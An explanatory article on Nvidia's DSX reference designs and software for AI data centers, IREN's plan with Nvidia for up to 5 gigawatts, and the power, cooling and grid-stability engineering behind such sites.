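# Nvidia's DSX designs for AI data centers and IREN's plan for up to 5 gigawatts

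## What is an AI factory, and who are Nvidia and IREN?

Nvidia is the main supplier of the processors that do most AI computing, and it calls very large AI data centers AI factories. DSX is its brand for a reference design for these data centers, meaning a documented design that others may copy or adapt, together with simulation tools and control software. IREN rents out AI processors from its own sites. On 7 May, the two companies announced that they intend to support up to 5 gigawatts of "DSX-aligned" infrastructure across IREN's data center projects over time (Nvidia, 2026). IREN also gave Nvidia a five-year right, subject to conditions, to buy up to $2.1 billion of IREN's shares.

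### What a GPU data center does

A data center is a building full of computers that people use over a network. In an ordinary data center, the computers mostly work independently. One might serve web pages while another stores a company's payroll, and if either breaks, the other keeps running. The computers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little taller than a person. A typical rack draws around 5 to 15 kilowatts, and fans and chilled air can remove the heat this produces.

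A GPU data center holds graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first made to draw video game graphics and that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. GPUs do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit the training examples. Inference runs the finished model to answer users.

Training makes these buildings unusual because thousands of GPUs work on one model at once. Each GPU processes its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before starting the next step, so one slow chip or bad cable can hold up all the rest. Designers pack the chips tightly because shorter connections are faster. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs so closely that they work as one machine, and it draws well over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Nearly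 all of that electricity turns into heat inside the rack.

Heat that concentrated is hard to remove with air, so most new designs pump liquid through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. Air is still enough for some GPUs. IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 7 May, a results filing with the US securities regulator, discloses a contract to supply Nvidia with computing from air-cooled GPUs in IREN's existing buildings at Childress, Texas.

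Madison Huang defined an AI factory as "purpose-built infrastructure dedicated to AI training and inference" in *AI Factories, Built Smarter*, a March 2025 post on Nvidia's blog. The term likens this infrastructure to a plant that takes in electricity and produces "intelligence". Huang expected many AI factories to reach gigawatt scale, but the definition sets no minimum size, so a 50-megawatt building full of GPUs also qualifies.

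A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Huang said that building an AI factory of that size takes tens of thousands of workers, nearly 5 billion components and more than 210,000 miles of fiber cable, and that each day of downtime can cost over $100 million. He did not explain how he calculated his figures, so they are best read as a supplier's rough estimates.

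### Gross power, IT load and PUE

Any figure in megawatts for a data center can mean one of two things. Gross power is all the electricity the site can draw, including what goes to pumps, chillers and fans and what transformers and cables lose as heat. IT load is the part that reaches the computers and network equipment. Engineers compare the two with a ratio, power usage effectiveness or PUE:

PUE = total electricity the facility uses ÷ electricity the IT equipment uses

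A PUE of 1.0 would mean every watt reached a computer. At 1.5, each watt of computing needs another half watt for everything else.

IREN's main AI project so far is Horizon 1 to 4, four liquid-cooled buildings at Childress that serve Microsoft. Baxtel's data center directory page *IREN* lists Horizon 1 at 50 megawatts of IT load and 75 megawatts gross. Four buildings of that size would total 200 megawatts of IT load and 300 megawatts gross.

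Dividing 300 by 200 gives 1.5, which is higher than the PUE IREN expects for these buildings. On the results call for IREN's 2025 financial year, management put the PUE of liquid cooling at Childress below 1.4 at peak and at about 1.2 on annual average, according to a Chinese-language record of the call, StatementDog's *IREN Ltd (IREN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. At those ratios, a building with 50 megawatts of computers, all running flat out, would draw about 60 megawatts on average and up to 70 in the worst hours, when the Texas heat makes the cooling plant work hardest. A ratio of 1.5 allows 75 megawatts per building, and the remaining 5 or so look like spare margin. The grid connection has to cover the worst hour, while the electricity bill depends on the average. Management gave these figures before Horizon 1 was running, so they are design expectations rather than measurements.

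Companies choose which figure to quote and often don't label it. SiliconANGLE's *AI data center firm IREN's stock soars after it strikes $2.1B deal* (2026) put the Microsoft contract at 200 megawatts of AI computing capacity, which is the IT load. Measured by grid connection, the same buildings come to 300 megawatts. IREN also changed how it measured its own targets between May and August 2026. In May it planned to expand to 480 megawatts in 2026 and 1,210 megawatts in 2027. IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 27 August gave the targets as approximately 0.3 and 0.8 gigawatts, with "(IT)" after each number. Without that label, IREN would appear to have cut its plans by about a third.

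| | Gross power | IT load | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1 | 75 MW | 50 MW | 1.5 |
| Horizon 1 to 4 | 300 MW | 200 MW | 1.5 |
| IREN's target for 2026 | 480 MW (May, no label) | about 300 MW (August) | 1.6 |
| IREN's target for 2027 | 1,210 MW (May, no label) | about 800 MW (August) | 1.5 |

The ratios in the last two rows are very close to Horizon's, so the May figures are almost certainly gross power, and the plan is probably the same one.

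Contract prices per megawatt also depend on whether the megawatts measure IT load or gross power. IREN reported in August that recent three-year contracts bring in more than $20 million per megawatt of IT load, apparently per year. At Horizon's ratio of IT load to gross power, that is about $13 million per megawatt of gross power.

Neither company said whether the 5 gigawatts in their announcement means gross power or only the power supplied to computers. It probably means gross power, because IREN uses the same number for its "secured power", the grid capacity it says it has rights to. At Horizon's ratio, 5 gigawatts of gross power would supply about 3.3 gigawatts of computers.

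### Reference designs and the usual alternative

Most large data centers are one-off engineering projects. A developer hires an architect, an electrical engineering firm, a mechanical firm for the cooling and a network specialist, and each picks equipment from its own suppliers. The next site has a different grid voltage, climate and building code, and perhaps different firms, so the developer has to redo much of the work.

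The parts depend on one another. If the chip supplier raises the power of a rack, the electrical engineers need heavier conductors. The extra heat also requires larger pipes and pumps, and because the pumps draw power, the electrical engineers have to revise their calculations. If the teams keep separate drawings, they may not discover a conflict until the equipment is on site. Huang called this one of the biggest challenges in building AI factories, saying that power, cooling and networking teams work in silos, which leads to inefficiency and potential failures. His claim is plausible, but he was introducing Nvidia software meant to fix the problem and gave no figures for the delays or faults that silos cause.

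A reference design saves developers from repeating much of this work. It specifies the parts, the layout and, most importantly, the interfaces, such as the voltage of the power supplied to a rack or the temperature of the coolant entering it. Suppliers can build to that specification, and a developer can start from a plan whose parts work together. Someone still has to find the land, get the permits and the grid connection, and adapt the plan to the site. The developer also gives up some freedom to choose other equipment, which matters when the company that created the design sells the most expensive part of it.

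Nvidia has one advantage in writing these designs, which is that it knows before anyone else what its next racks will need. Data center buildings last through several generations of chips, so their owners have to guess what later chips will require. IREN faced this problem at Horizon 1. Management said on the 2025 call that the company had changed the building's electrical and mechanical design to accept lower-density racks, while keeping the option of installing Rubin GPUs, which Nvidia had not yet released.

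### IREN, a bitcoin miner with grid connections

The brothers Daniel and Will Roberts founded IREN in Australia in November 2018 as Iris Energy, to mine bitcoin. Bitcoin miners run machines that repeatedly guess at a numerical puzzle for a chance to win newly issued coins. Anyone can buy the machines, so profit depends heavily on the price of electricity, and miners looked for places where power was cheap and plentiful.

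Iris Energy's first such place was a closed lumber mill at Canal Flats, British Columbia, where a 30-megawatt site running on hydroelectricity opened in 2019. Two more sites in the province brought the total to 160 megawatts. After listing on Nasdaq in November 2021, the company moved into Texas, where, according to Baxtel, it bought 420 acres at Childress with a direct connection to a 345-kilovolt transmission line. The Childress site grew to 750 megawatts. The company changed its name to IREN in November 2024 as it turned towards AI.

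By then, AI developers lacked sites with enough grid power. A utility that receives a request for several hundred megawatts has to study the effect on its network, and often has to build lines and a substation, which can take years. A bitcoin miner with a working substation and spare land can skip much of that wait. In August 2026, Daniel Roberts said the company was founded on the idea that "the digital world can scale almost instantly, but the physical world cannot". That simplifies the history, since the company spent its first years mining bitcoin, but its accounts do show that the lasting value was in the land and grid connections, which could be used for AI. IREN wrote off $638.8 million of assets in the year to June 2026, mostly because it was retiring mining machines, which were of no use for AI, to make room for GPUs.

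A mining site needs major upgrades, especially to its backup power and cooling, before it can serve as a GPU data center. Miners can shut down when electricity is expensive and lose only the coins they would have mined, so they can manage with simple buildings and little or no backup power. Customers who rent GPUs expect them to stay on. For its conversion at Prince George, British Columbia, IREN planned in 2025 to install backup generators for all the GPUs, along with uninterruptible power supplies, which are batteries that keep the GPUs running until the generators start. In October 2024 an investor sued IREN in New York, alleging that it had oversold its Childress site as fit for demanding computing when the site lacked backup power lines and suitable cooling.

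IREN now makes most of its money by renting out GPUs. It owns the land, the buildings and the chips, unlike a landlord who leases space to tenants with their own computers. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers, which are whole machines without software for sharing them, while others have IREN build and run a custom cluster, as SiliconANGLE described. Microsoft is the largest known customer, under a $9.7 billion contract from November 2025, and the AI companies Cohere, Perplexity and Figure AI signed up more recently. IREN has to buy the GPUs before it can rent them out. It covers part of this large cost with loans and part with customers' advance payments, which in recent contracts covered 45 to 55 percent of GPU spending.

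IREN's main source of revenue changed quickly from bitcoin mining to AI in mid-2026. When IREN and Nvidia announced their plan for up to 5 gigawatts in May, IREN's most recent quarterly accounts still showed over three quarters of its revenue coming from bitcoin. Over the full year to June, mining brought in $578.2 million and AI $128.8 million, but in the last quarter of that year AI was slightly ahead, with $70.5 million against $66.7 million. Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* reports that AI brought in $200 million and mining $28 million in the quarter to September.

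Nvidia designs the GPUs that IREN buys, and the racks and networks around them. It is also IREN's customer, through the air-cooled contract at Childress, worth $3.4 billion over five years. Nvidia has also become a large investor in the companies around its business. SiliconANGLE counted the IREN deal among a string of multibillion-dollar agreements within a few weeks, including ones with the glass and fiber maker Corning and the chip company Marvell. It called Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares a $2.1 billion "commitment", which is too strong, because Nvidia may let the right lapse without buying any.

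## What does DSX consist of?

A company can adopt DSX's engineering documents, its computer model of an example site or its software without the others, so a data center may run DSX software without following the DSX design. Since Nvidia first used the name in October 2025, it has expanded what the name covers and renamed several of the parts.

### From simulation tool to platform

DSX grew out of simulation software. Nvidia introduced a blueprint for AI factory digital twins, computer models for testing a facility's design and operation, in a March 2025 post by Madison Huang. The blueprint ran on Omniverse, Nvidia's software for industrial 3D simulation, and connected tools that engineers already used, such as Cadence's for heat and airflow and ETAP's for electrical systems.

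In September 2025, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck announced that the company was also developing reference designs for whole facilities. The engineering firm Jacobs would coordinate the physical and digital parts. Nvidia expected to complete the expanded blueprint in 2026.

Nvidia introduced the name DSX on 28 October 2025, when chief executive Jensen Huang presented Omniverse DSX, a blueprint for sites from 100 megawatts to several gigawatts. Nvidia said it had validated the blueprint at its research center in Manassas, Virginia, on a site owned by the data center landlord Digital Realty. But in a press release the same day, Nvidia said the center would host its first machines from Vera Rubin, the hardware generation after Blackwell, and would "lay the groundwork" for Omniverse DSX. Nvidia may well have tested its design methods and some equipment at Manassas by then, but it can't have tested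 a working Vera Rubin site, let alone a gigawatt one. Its launch post gave no test results.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces reference design for colossal gigawatt-scale Omniverse DSX data centers* reported that DSX "underpins real deployments", including the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Builders started work there more than a year before Nvidia announced DSX, so the site is weak evidence that anyone had built from the finished design.

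On 16 March 2026, Nvidia released the Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory reference design, written for a specific generation of machines, and made the digital-twin blueprint generally available. This was the version of DSX that existed seven weeks later, when Nvidia and IREN announced their 5-gigawatt plan and used the term "DSX-aligned".

Nvidia began calling DSX a "platform" on 31 May, when it added two more products, DSX OS and DSX MaxLPS. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* described these announcements as shifting the emphasis from how many GPUs a building can hold to how much useful computing each megawatt can produce. Nvidia named IREN among eight cloud companies that were deploying "core components" of DSX, but didn't say which components IREN had installed or where. It also warned that many of the products in the announcement "remain in various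 stages" and would be available if and when it finished them.

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia announced the latest addition, DSX POD, a reference design for AI factories in containers. Manufacturers would install and test the computers, cabling and liquid cooling before delivery. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026), Nvidia expects this to cut deployment from six months to as little as 14 days, with deliveries starting in early 2027. The estimate applies only to sites where the power, cooling and network connections are ready for the containers, and preparing a site can take years.

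Foxconn will make the first of these containers in Houston, at a rate of nearly 500 Vera Rubin racks a month (Takahashi, *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy*, 1 December 2026). If each rack draws well over 100 kilowatts, as other NVL72 racks do, a month's output would add more than 50 megawatts of IT load.

### The documents, the model and the software

The reference design covers computing, networking and storage, as well as the building's power, cooling, controls, structure and architecture. Nvidia writes a new version for each hardware generation. In May 2026 it listed three documents: one for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack system, one for the facilities that house it, and a more general guide to facility design.

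The Omniverse DSX Blueprint turns that design into a digital twin. It contains a 3D model of an example 50-acre site, including the computing building and its supporting equipment, and a web application for changing the layout and running tests. For example, a user can simulate a power failure and see overloaded equipment turn purple. Nvidia supplies sample layouts for the Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 racks, although it describes the blueprint as fully compatible with the Vera Rubin design. Nvidia's *Overview* of the blueprint cautions developers that it is an example to build on and "not a turn-key application". An engineering firm would have to replace the sample site with its own and might have to rewrite much of the software.

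The rest of DSX is mostly software for running a site. In December 2026, Nvidia's product page listed six DSX technologies: the reference design, Sim, MaxLPS, Flex, Exchange and OS. The table adds two items that Nvidia presents separately or as part of another component.

| Name | What it does | History |
|---|---|---|
| Reference Design | Specifies the computing equipment and building for one hardware generation | Vera Rubin version released in March 2026 |
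| DSX Sim | Tests designs and operating plans in simulation | Named in March 2026; now includes the older blueprint |
| DSX Air | Simulates GPUs, switches and their software before the hardware arrives | Also called NVIDIA Air; part of DSX Sim |
| DSX MaxLPS | Fits more computing into a fixed power budget | Follows DSX Boost and DSX Max-Q |
| DSX Flex | Changes a site's power use in response to the grid | Same name since October 2025 |
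| DSX Exchange | Carries messages between computing and building systems | Same name since October 2025 |
| DSX OS | Sets up, schedules and monitors GPU machines | Added in May 2026 |
| DSX POD | Specifies AI factories in containers | Added in October 2026 |

The power-saving software has had the most names. It started in October 2025 as DSX Boost, which ran GPUs at "Max-Q", Nvidia's term for the point of best performance per watt. By March 2026, Nvidia was calling it DSX Max-Q. The December product page lists only MaxLPS, which also covers cooling and hardware inside the rack. LPS probably stands for land, power and shell, which a data center developer provides before the computers arrive. Nvidia seems to have absorbed Max-Q into MaxLPS, though its web page for the blueprint still advertises Max-Q.

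When Nvidia changed the name, it also changed its headline claim from up to 30 percent higher GPU throughput to up to 40 percent more GPUs. A GPU running at its most efficient point does less work than one at full power, so 40 percent more GPUs won't produce 40 percent more output. The higher number therefore isn't evidence that the software improved.

DSX OS is an official Nvidia product, and the company claims a trademark on the name. It is a collection of programs for managing thousands of GPU machines, not an operating system like Windows or Linux. The programs come from software Nvidia built for its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. NVIDIA Infra Controller prepares a server for a new customer and keeps customers' machines isolated from one another. AI Cluster Runtime records which software versions work together, so that machines don't gradually end up with mismatched software. NVSentinel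 finds faulty GPUs, stops sending them work and moves their jobs elsewhere. Other programs assign GPUs to jobs or spread a model across many machines to answer users.

Operators can use one of these programs without adopting the others. Nvidia lists IREN among the companies integrating Nvidia's tools for setting up servers, which fit IREN's business of renting out bare-metal machines. Integrating these tools is a much smaller step than constructing a building to the reference design.

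### How DSX Exchange connects chips to pumps

In a data center, computing staff usually use one group of control systems to manage servers and assign work to them, while facilities staff use a separate building management system to monitor and adjust the pumps, chillers and electrical gear. The software that assigns a job to a rack may therefore receive no warning that the rack's cooling is failing.

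DSX Exchange passes messages between the two groups. In Nvidia's *Why a Message Bus*, the company uses a coolant leak to explain how it works:

1. The building management system detects a leak at a rack.
2. It sends one message about the leak to Exchange, under a label called a topic.
3. Exchange immediately delivers the message to every program that has subscribed to that topic.
4. One program stops giving the affected machines new work, while another moves their current jobs to other racks. The facilities system can respond to the leak itself, and an alert goes to the staff.

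Without a shared message system, each of those programs would have to check the building system repeatedly for changes. Checking every five minutes would be too slow for a leak, and dozens of programs checking every second would burden the building system with requests that almost always return no change.

Each message gives the current value of a reading, such as a coolant temperature of 24 degrees, rather than the change in it. Each source also repeats its current values from time to time, so a program that misses a message can get the correct value from the next one.

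Requests can also go in the other direction. Before an expected heavy job, for example, software on the computing side can request cooler liquid from a coolant distribution unit, the machine that pumps liquid to the racks, by publishing the temperature it needs. The building management system always makes the final decision. Following its own rules, it may accept the request, ignore it, or limit it to a range that the facilities staff have set. It then publishes the target it has chosen, and the requesting software reads it.

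The same connections serve other parts of DSX. Nvidia's *Architecture*, a guide to Exchange, describes electrical meters sending live readings to MaxLPS, which uses them to divide power among the racks. A request from the grid to reduce demand can pass through Flex to the software that schedules jobs. GPUs can send their temperatures to a program that adjusts the cooling before they overheat.

To make DSX work with existing equipment, Nvidia chose MQTT 3.1.1, an old and simple messaging standard that most makers of building controls already support. According to Nvidia's *Integrator Quickstart*, programmers can connect their own systems with ordinary MQTT software, without a special DSX library.

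Joining these systems also creates a security risk. When the cooling controls are on a separate network, someone who breaks into a server can't easily reach the pumps. With Exchange, an intruder who has the right credentials could request warmer coolant. The building system's limits should block the worst requests if staff have set them sensibly. False readings may be the harder problem, because other programs act on them automatically. A forged leak message could take healthy racks out of service, and a forged grid signal could make a whole site reduce its computing.

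Nvidia's main defenses are checking the identity of each program that connects and restricting which topics it can read or write. The design also divides a large site into separate clusters and lets only selected topics pass between them. These protections depend on careful setup. The code includes an option with no identity checks, presumably for testing. Nvidia also warns that if an operator lists the same topic in two of the routing settings, installation will show no error, but the message server will crash repeatedly.

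AI agents make the question more pressing because Nvidia plans to give them access to tools across DSX OS, so that an agent could connect a GPU fault with a rise in temperature and see "the entire operational surface of the factory". An agent with that much access could do a lot of damage if someone tricked it or it made a mistake. Nvidia has been somewhat cautious. According to its *Deploying Release Candidates*, the component that links its newer Agent Gateway to other systems is off by default. Nvidia's *Validation* page describes checks of logins, permissions and recovery from failures, all in a small local test environment. Those checks can catch programming errors, but they can't replace an attack exercise at a working data center.

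### How open is DSX?

Nvidia has called the DSX software "open, modular and composable", which is accurate for some of it. The code for *DSX Exchange* is public on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. It can run without an Nvidia GPU. But users get no guaranteed support, so an operator that relies on it has to fix urgent problems itself or pay someone else to.

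Much of DSX OS is also free. *NVIDIA DSX OS*, a guide by the software vendor Saturn Cloud, describes most of its components as having the same Apache license. Since that doesn't cover every component, a company would need to check each program's license before building a business on it. The blueprint's code is also on GitHub, but separate trial terms govern the version that Nvidia hosts online.

MaxLPS is harder to classify. Nvidia introduced it in May as open source software but now describes it as a suite of "chip, thermal, system, and software technologies", which includes more than software. In November 2026, Nvidia's documentation page linked to public code for Sim, OS and Exchange, but not for MaxLPS or Flex.

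The reference design itself is not public. In May, Nvidia restricted the documents to members of its partner network, and in November it told readers to contact their Nvidia representative for access. IREN is an Nvidia cloud partner and presumably has them. The two companies describe their plan as "DSX-aligned", but a local official, an investor or an independent engineer can't simply download the most detailed requirements and check whether a building meets them.

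Other products come only from Nvidia, including the GPUs, racks and network equipment that the design assumes. Nvidia gives away one way of connecting computers to building controls, but another requires a paid license for Mission Control, its commercial software for operating GPU clusters. Mission Control can exchange leak warnings with a building management system, and Nvidia warns that attempts to set up this connection without a license will fail.

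| Access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Public and free | DSX Exchange, most of DSX OS, the blueprint's code, general documentation |
| Through an Nvidia partner account | The detailed reference designs |
| Bought from Nvidia or its resellers | GPUs, racks, network equipment, Mission Control |

Free software helps Nvidia sell hardware. Cloud companies that can set up and repair Nvidia machines with free tools have less reason to write their own or try a competitor's chips. They still benefit from the tools, and the Apache license prevents Nvidia from taking back code it has already released.

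### Who supplies the rest

Nvidia doesn't make chillers, transformers or buildings, so other companies supply them to match its design. Many of these companies also provide digital models of their products, so engineers can try out a pump or generator in the digital twin before anyone orders it.

Jacobs does the engineering that integrates the parts and has developed its own digital-twin service from the blueprint. Trane Technologies works on cooling. Eaton provides models of its electrical equipment, and Schneider Electric contributes equipment and its ETAP software for simulating power systems. Vertiv and the construction company Bechtel deliver sections of a data center that they build and test in a factory.

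Some suppliers have written more detailed designs of their own. Vertiv sells a prefabricated system called OneCore in standard blocks of 12.5 megawatts, according to Digital Terminal's *Vertiv Supports NVIDIA Vera Rubin DSX with Converged Physical Infrastructure*. EMR Online's *Siemens and partners develop reference architecture purpose-built for NVIDIA AI data centers* describes an electrical and control design for Vera Rubin sites that Siemens worked on with Nvidia and the battery company Fluence. Two sites could follow DSX and still have different switchgear, cooling equipment and floor plans.

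Nvidia has some influence over which suppliers get the business, even for equipment it doesn't sell. It gives a "DSX Ready" label to products that meet its requirements, and it runs an online marketplace of approved equipment. For large batteries, it publishes the test procedure and lets suppliers run the tests themselves. The label could save a developer from repeating the same checks at every site.

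Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, told Tom's Hardware that customers can "choose and replace" parts of the design as they feel necessary, and that Nvidia tests the components of its blueprints together. Those tests can't cover parts that a customer substitutes, so if IREN changes the design to suit its existing sites, it will have to make sure that the result still works.

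## How does the design carry power from the grid to the chips?

Electricity reaches a large AI data center at 100,000 volts or more, and the circuits inside a GPU run on about one volt. Transformers and other converters lower the voltage in steps. Power equals voltage times current, so delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, which heats conductors and requires thicker ones. Engineers therefore keep the voltage high for most of the route and make the last reductions close to the chip. Equipment along the route also converts the grid's alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second, into the steady direct current (DC) that chips use.

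### The route through a DSX site

Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, which draws on an August 2026 design guide, outlines how power reaches the rack. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes the equipment in the rack.

| Step | Voltage | What DSX specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Utility line | At least 100 kV, typically 230 kV | Separate paths for the GPUs and the network core |
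| Substation | 230 kV to 34.5 kV | Four sets of main switchgear, of which three can carry the load |
| Site distribution | 34.5 kV AC | Cable loops, so that power can reach a switchboard from either end |
| Building transformers | 34.5 kV to 480 V | Separate 4,160-volt supply for the chillers |
| Row | 480 V AC | Cables that run straight to each rack |
| Rack power shelves | 480 V AC to 54 V DC | Four units, of which three can carry the load |
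| Computer trays | 54 V to about 12 V, then about 1 V | Small converters close to the chips |

Nvidia's example site draws about 263 megawatts, including cooling. Carrying that power at 230 kilovolts takes about 660 amperes in each wire. At 480 volts, it would take more than 300,000 amperes, so the design puts the last large transformers at the building instead of at the substation.

Every conversion turns some electricity into heat, so five steps that each lost 2 percent would deliver about 90 percent of the power. Large transformers usually lose less than 1 percent, while the small converters beside the chips lose considerably more. Nvidia's overview gives no losses for individual steps, but its *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* (October 2025) put the end-to-end efficiency of traditional systems below 90 percent in some cases.

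Traditional power systems include an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which typically converts the electricity to DC and back to AC on its way to the racks. DSX does not use a UPS for the GPUs. This avoids the conversion, but the GPUs lose their protection against short outages.

### Why Nvidia wants 800 volts

In today's racks, copper bars carry 54-volt DC from the power shelves to the computers. For a rack that draws 200 kilowatts, the current is:

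- 200,000 watts ÷ 54 volts ≈ 3,700 amperes
- 200,000 watts ÷ 800 volts = 250 amperes

The heat from a conductor equals the square of the current times the resistance. At 800 volts the current is about 15 times lower, so the same copper bar would give off about 220 times less heat. If the bar's resistance were a ten-thousandth of an ohm, the loss would fall from about 1,370 watts to 6. In practice, an engineer would choose a thinner bar. A bar with a fifteenth of the copper would have 15 times the resistance and lose about 93 watts, so both the copper and the heat would fall by a factor of about 15.

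The main reason for the change is the difficulty of fitting the copper and the power supplies into the rack, rather than the electricity wasted in the bars. Even 1,370 watts is less than 1 percent of the rack's power. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Aalborg University in Denmark, also concludes that rising current is forcing the change more than efficiency is. In May 2025, Nvidia estimated that a 1-megawatt rack would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bars at 54 volts, and that its power shelves would leave no room for computers.

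Huntington and Tu set out four generations of rack power equipment. The currents in this table follow from the same division as above.

| Generation | Most power per rack | Voltage inside the rack | Current at 54 V | Current at 800 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 kW | 54 V | 2,700 A | 180 A |
| 2 (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 330 kW | 54 V | 6,100 A | 410 A |
| 3 (liquid-cooled power equipment) | 570 kW | 54 V | 10,600 A | 710 A |
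| 4 (planned) | Approaching 1 MW | 800 V | 18,500 A | 1,250 A |

Vera Rubin racks can run on ordinary AC and need an 800-volt supply only in certain cases, such as when a customer wants backup batteries beside the racks. In May 2025, Nvidia expected full-scale production of 800-volt data centers to coincide with its Kyber racks in 2027, and it said that 54-volt power runs into physical limits above 200 kilowatts. In the later white paper, Nvidia extends 54-volt power to 570 kilowatts by cooling the power equipment with liquid.

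Nvidia plans to introduce 800-volt DC through three kinds of equipment. The first is a "power rack" that stands beside the computers and converts AC to 800-volt DC, so the building's wiring can stay as it is. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* scheduled it for the second half of 2026. A larger unit at the end of a row, supplying up to 2 megawatts, is expected no earlier than the third quarter of 2027. For new buildings, Nvidia proposes outdoor power blocks of about 4.8 megawatts. It eventually wants electronic transformers to convert 34.5-kilovolt AC directly to 800-volt DC, but most on the market accept only about 15 kilovolts. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation around 2029.

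With a power rack, the computer rack still converts the 800 volts to 54, so its copper bars carry as much current as before. The change mainly frees space in the computer rack, because the bulky AC equipment moves to the adjacent rack. The full saving in copper will come only with racks that take 800 volts to each computer tray, where a single converter will reduce it to about 12 volts beside the GPU.

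For now, DSX is mainly an AC design. Nvidia is adding 800-volt options to it and expects the two systems to coexist, so IREN could build a "DSX-aligned" site without any 800-volt equipment.

### How much electricity 800 volts would save

Nvidia claimed in May 2025, without publishing measurements, that 800-volt systems would improve end-to-end efficiency by up to 5 percent over 54-volt systems. At a site that draws 100 megawatts, this would leave up to about 5 more megawatts for computing. Nvidia's current product page says moving to 800 volts can eliminate or simplify conversion stages "depending on the facility design". Huntington and Tu list a full study of costs and reliability as work still to do.

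Song and colleagues agree that fewer conversions should reduce losses, but they don't give a percentage. There also seem to be no public measurements from a working 800-volt AI site, so 5 percent is best read as a supplier's upper estimate. DSX may have less to gain than a traditional data center because it has already removed the UPS from the GPUs' supply.

The copper savings in the building's wiring are uncertain too. Nvidia said in May 2025 that a conductor of a given size can carry 85 percent more power at 800 volts DC than at 415 volts AC, then raised the figure to 157 percent in October. If each wire carries the same current, the gain is about 67 percent per wire, or 123 percent if the AC cable includes a neutral wire. DSX already uses 480 volts, which reduces the gain to about 44 percent without a neutral wire. That is still useful but much smaller than the fifteenfold reduction inside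 the rack.

Direct current is also harder to interrupt. Alternating current passes through zero twice in each cycle, which helps extinguish the electric arc that forms when a breaker opens or a connector comes loose. With direct current, the arc can keep burning. In Nvidia's design, a locking mechanism cuts the power before a technician can unplug a rack. Nvidia is also developing electronic breakers that act in less than a millisecond, although the first sites will probably use mechanical ones that can take about 20 milliseconds. Nvidia's engineers are still comparing four ways of grounding the system.

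### Why a training site's demand swings

GPUs that train the same model compute and exchange results in step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, uses readings from large training jobs to show that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while computing and can fall almost to idle during the exchange. The cycle repeats about once a second or once every few tens of seconds, depending on the job. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the computing phase at 55 to 80 percent of each cycle.

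The GPUs in a training job increase and decrease their power use together, so the demand of a whole site can swing by tens of megawatts. Demand is steadier in an ordinary data center because the fluctuations from thousands of unrelated tasks average out.

Grid operators must balance supply and demand at every moment, and most power plants can't change their output that quickly. Some operators therefore limit how fast a large customer's demand may change. Song and colleagues give limits of 10 megawatts per minute in Alberta and up to 60 in Denmark. A jump of 20 megawatts in one second is 120 times the Alberta limit.

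The frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size. Parts of a grid have natural frequencies, and repeated pushes at one of them can build into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues found that, in their data from AI training, most of the variation in power occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. That range overlaps with the frequencies at which parts of a grid can oscillate against each other, which are below one cycle per second for regions joined by long transmission lines and about 1 to 2.5 for neighboring power plants.

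Turbine shafts can also twist back and forth until the metal weakens. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) warns that unsmoothed training loads might damage nearby generators and turbines. Siemens Energy sells equipment to smooth these loads, so it has an interest in the warning. The paper by Choukse and colleagues raises the same danger but puts the shafts' natural frequencies at about 7 cycles per second and above, well above the main frequency of the training loads. The risk to transmission lines and groups of power plants looks more direct.

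In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off oscillations in the grid. They caused no serious disruption, but stopped only when operators shut the unit down. The unit's output was swinging by about 200 megawatts, and Choukse and colleagues note that the power drawn by large training jobs could swing by much more.

Song and colleagues also list two oscillations linked to large electronic loads, one of 14.7 cycles per second at a data center on the utility Dominion's network and one of about 23 cycles per second in Texas. Both were much faster than a training cycle. They probably came from power converters interacting with one another or with the grid, so smoothing the GPUs' work might not prevent them.

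### How software, capacitors and batteries smooth the swings

One solution is to run dummy calculations on the GPUs while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that does this whenever a GPU's activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it wasted electricity and used considerable processor time to check the GPUs every millisecond. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar program on a large working cluster. The cluster's engineers chose a version that runs continuously, because one that reacted to events would have required major changes to PyTorch, the software they use for training.

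Nvidia has built smoothing into its hardware. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes three mechanisms:

1. When a job starts, a controller raises the GPUs' power limit gradually.
2. While the job runs, capacitors in the power shelves charge when demand is low and discharge when it is high.
3. When the job stops, the GPUs deliberately burn power and reduce it at a rate the grid can accept.

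Nvidia found that the new power shelves cut peak demand by 30 percent in a test where it trained a language model on one rack. A lower peak lets a developer run more racks on the same grid connection. The test didn't measure how thousands of racks behave together.

The capacitors store 65 joules per GPU, enough to supply one kilowatt for 65 milliseconds. If a GPU's draw fell by one kilowatt for the last fifth of every second, flattening that cycle completely would take about 160 joules, more than twice what the capacitors hold. They work best on faster swings, while software or larger batteries handle the slower ones.

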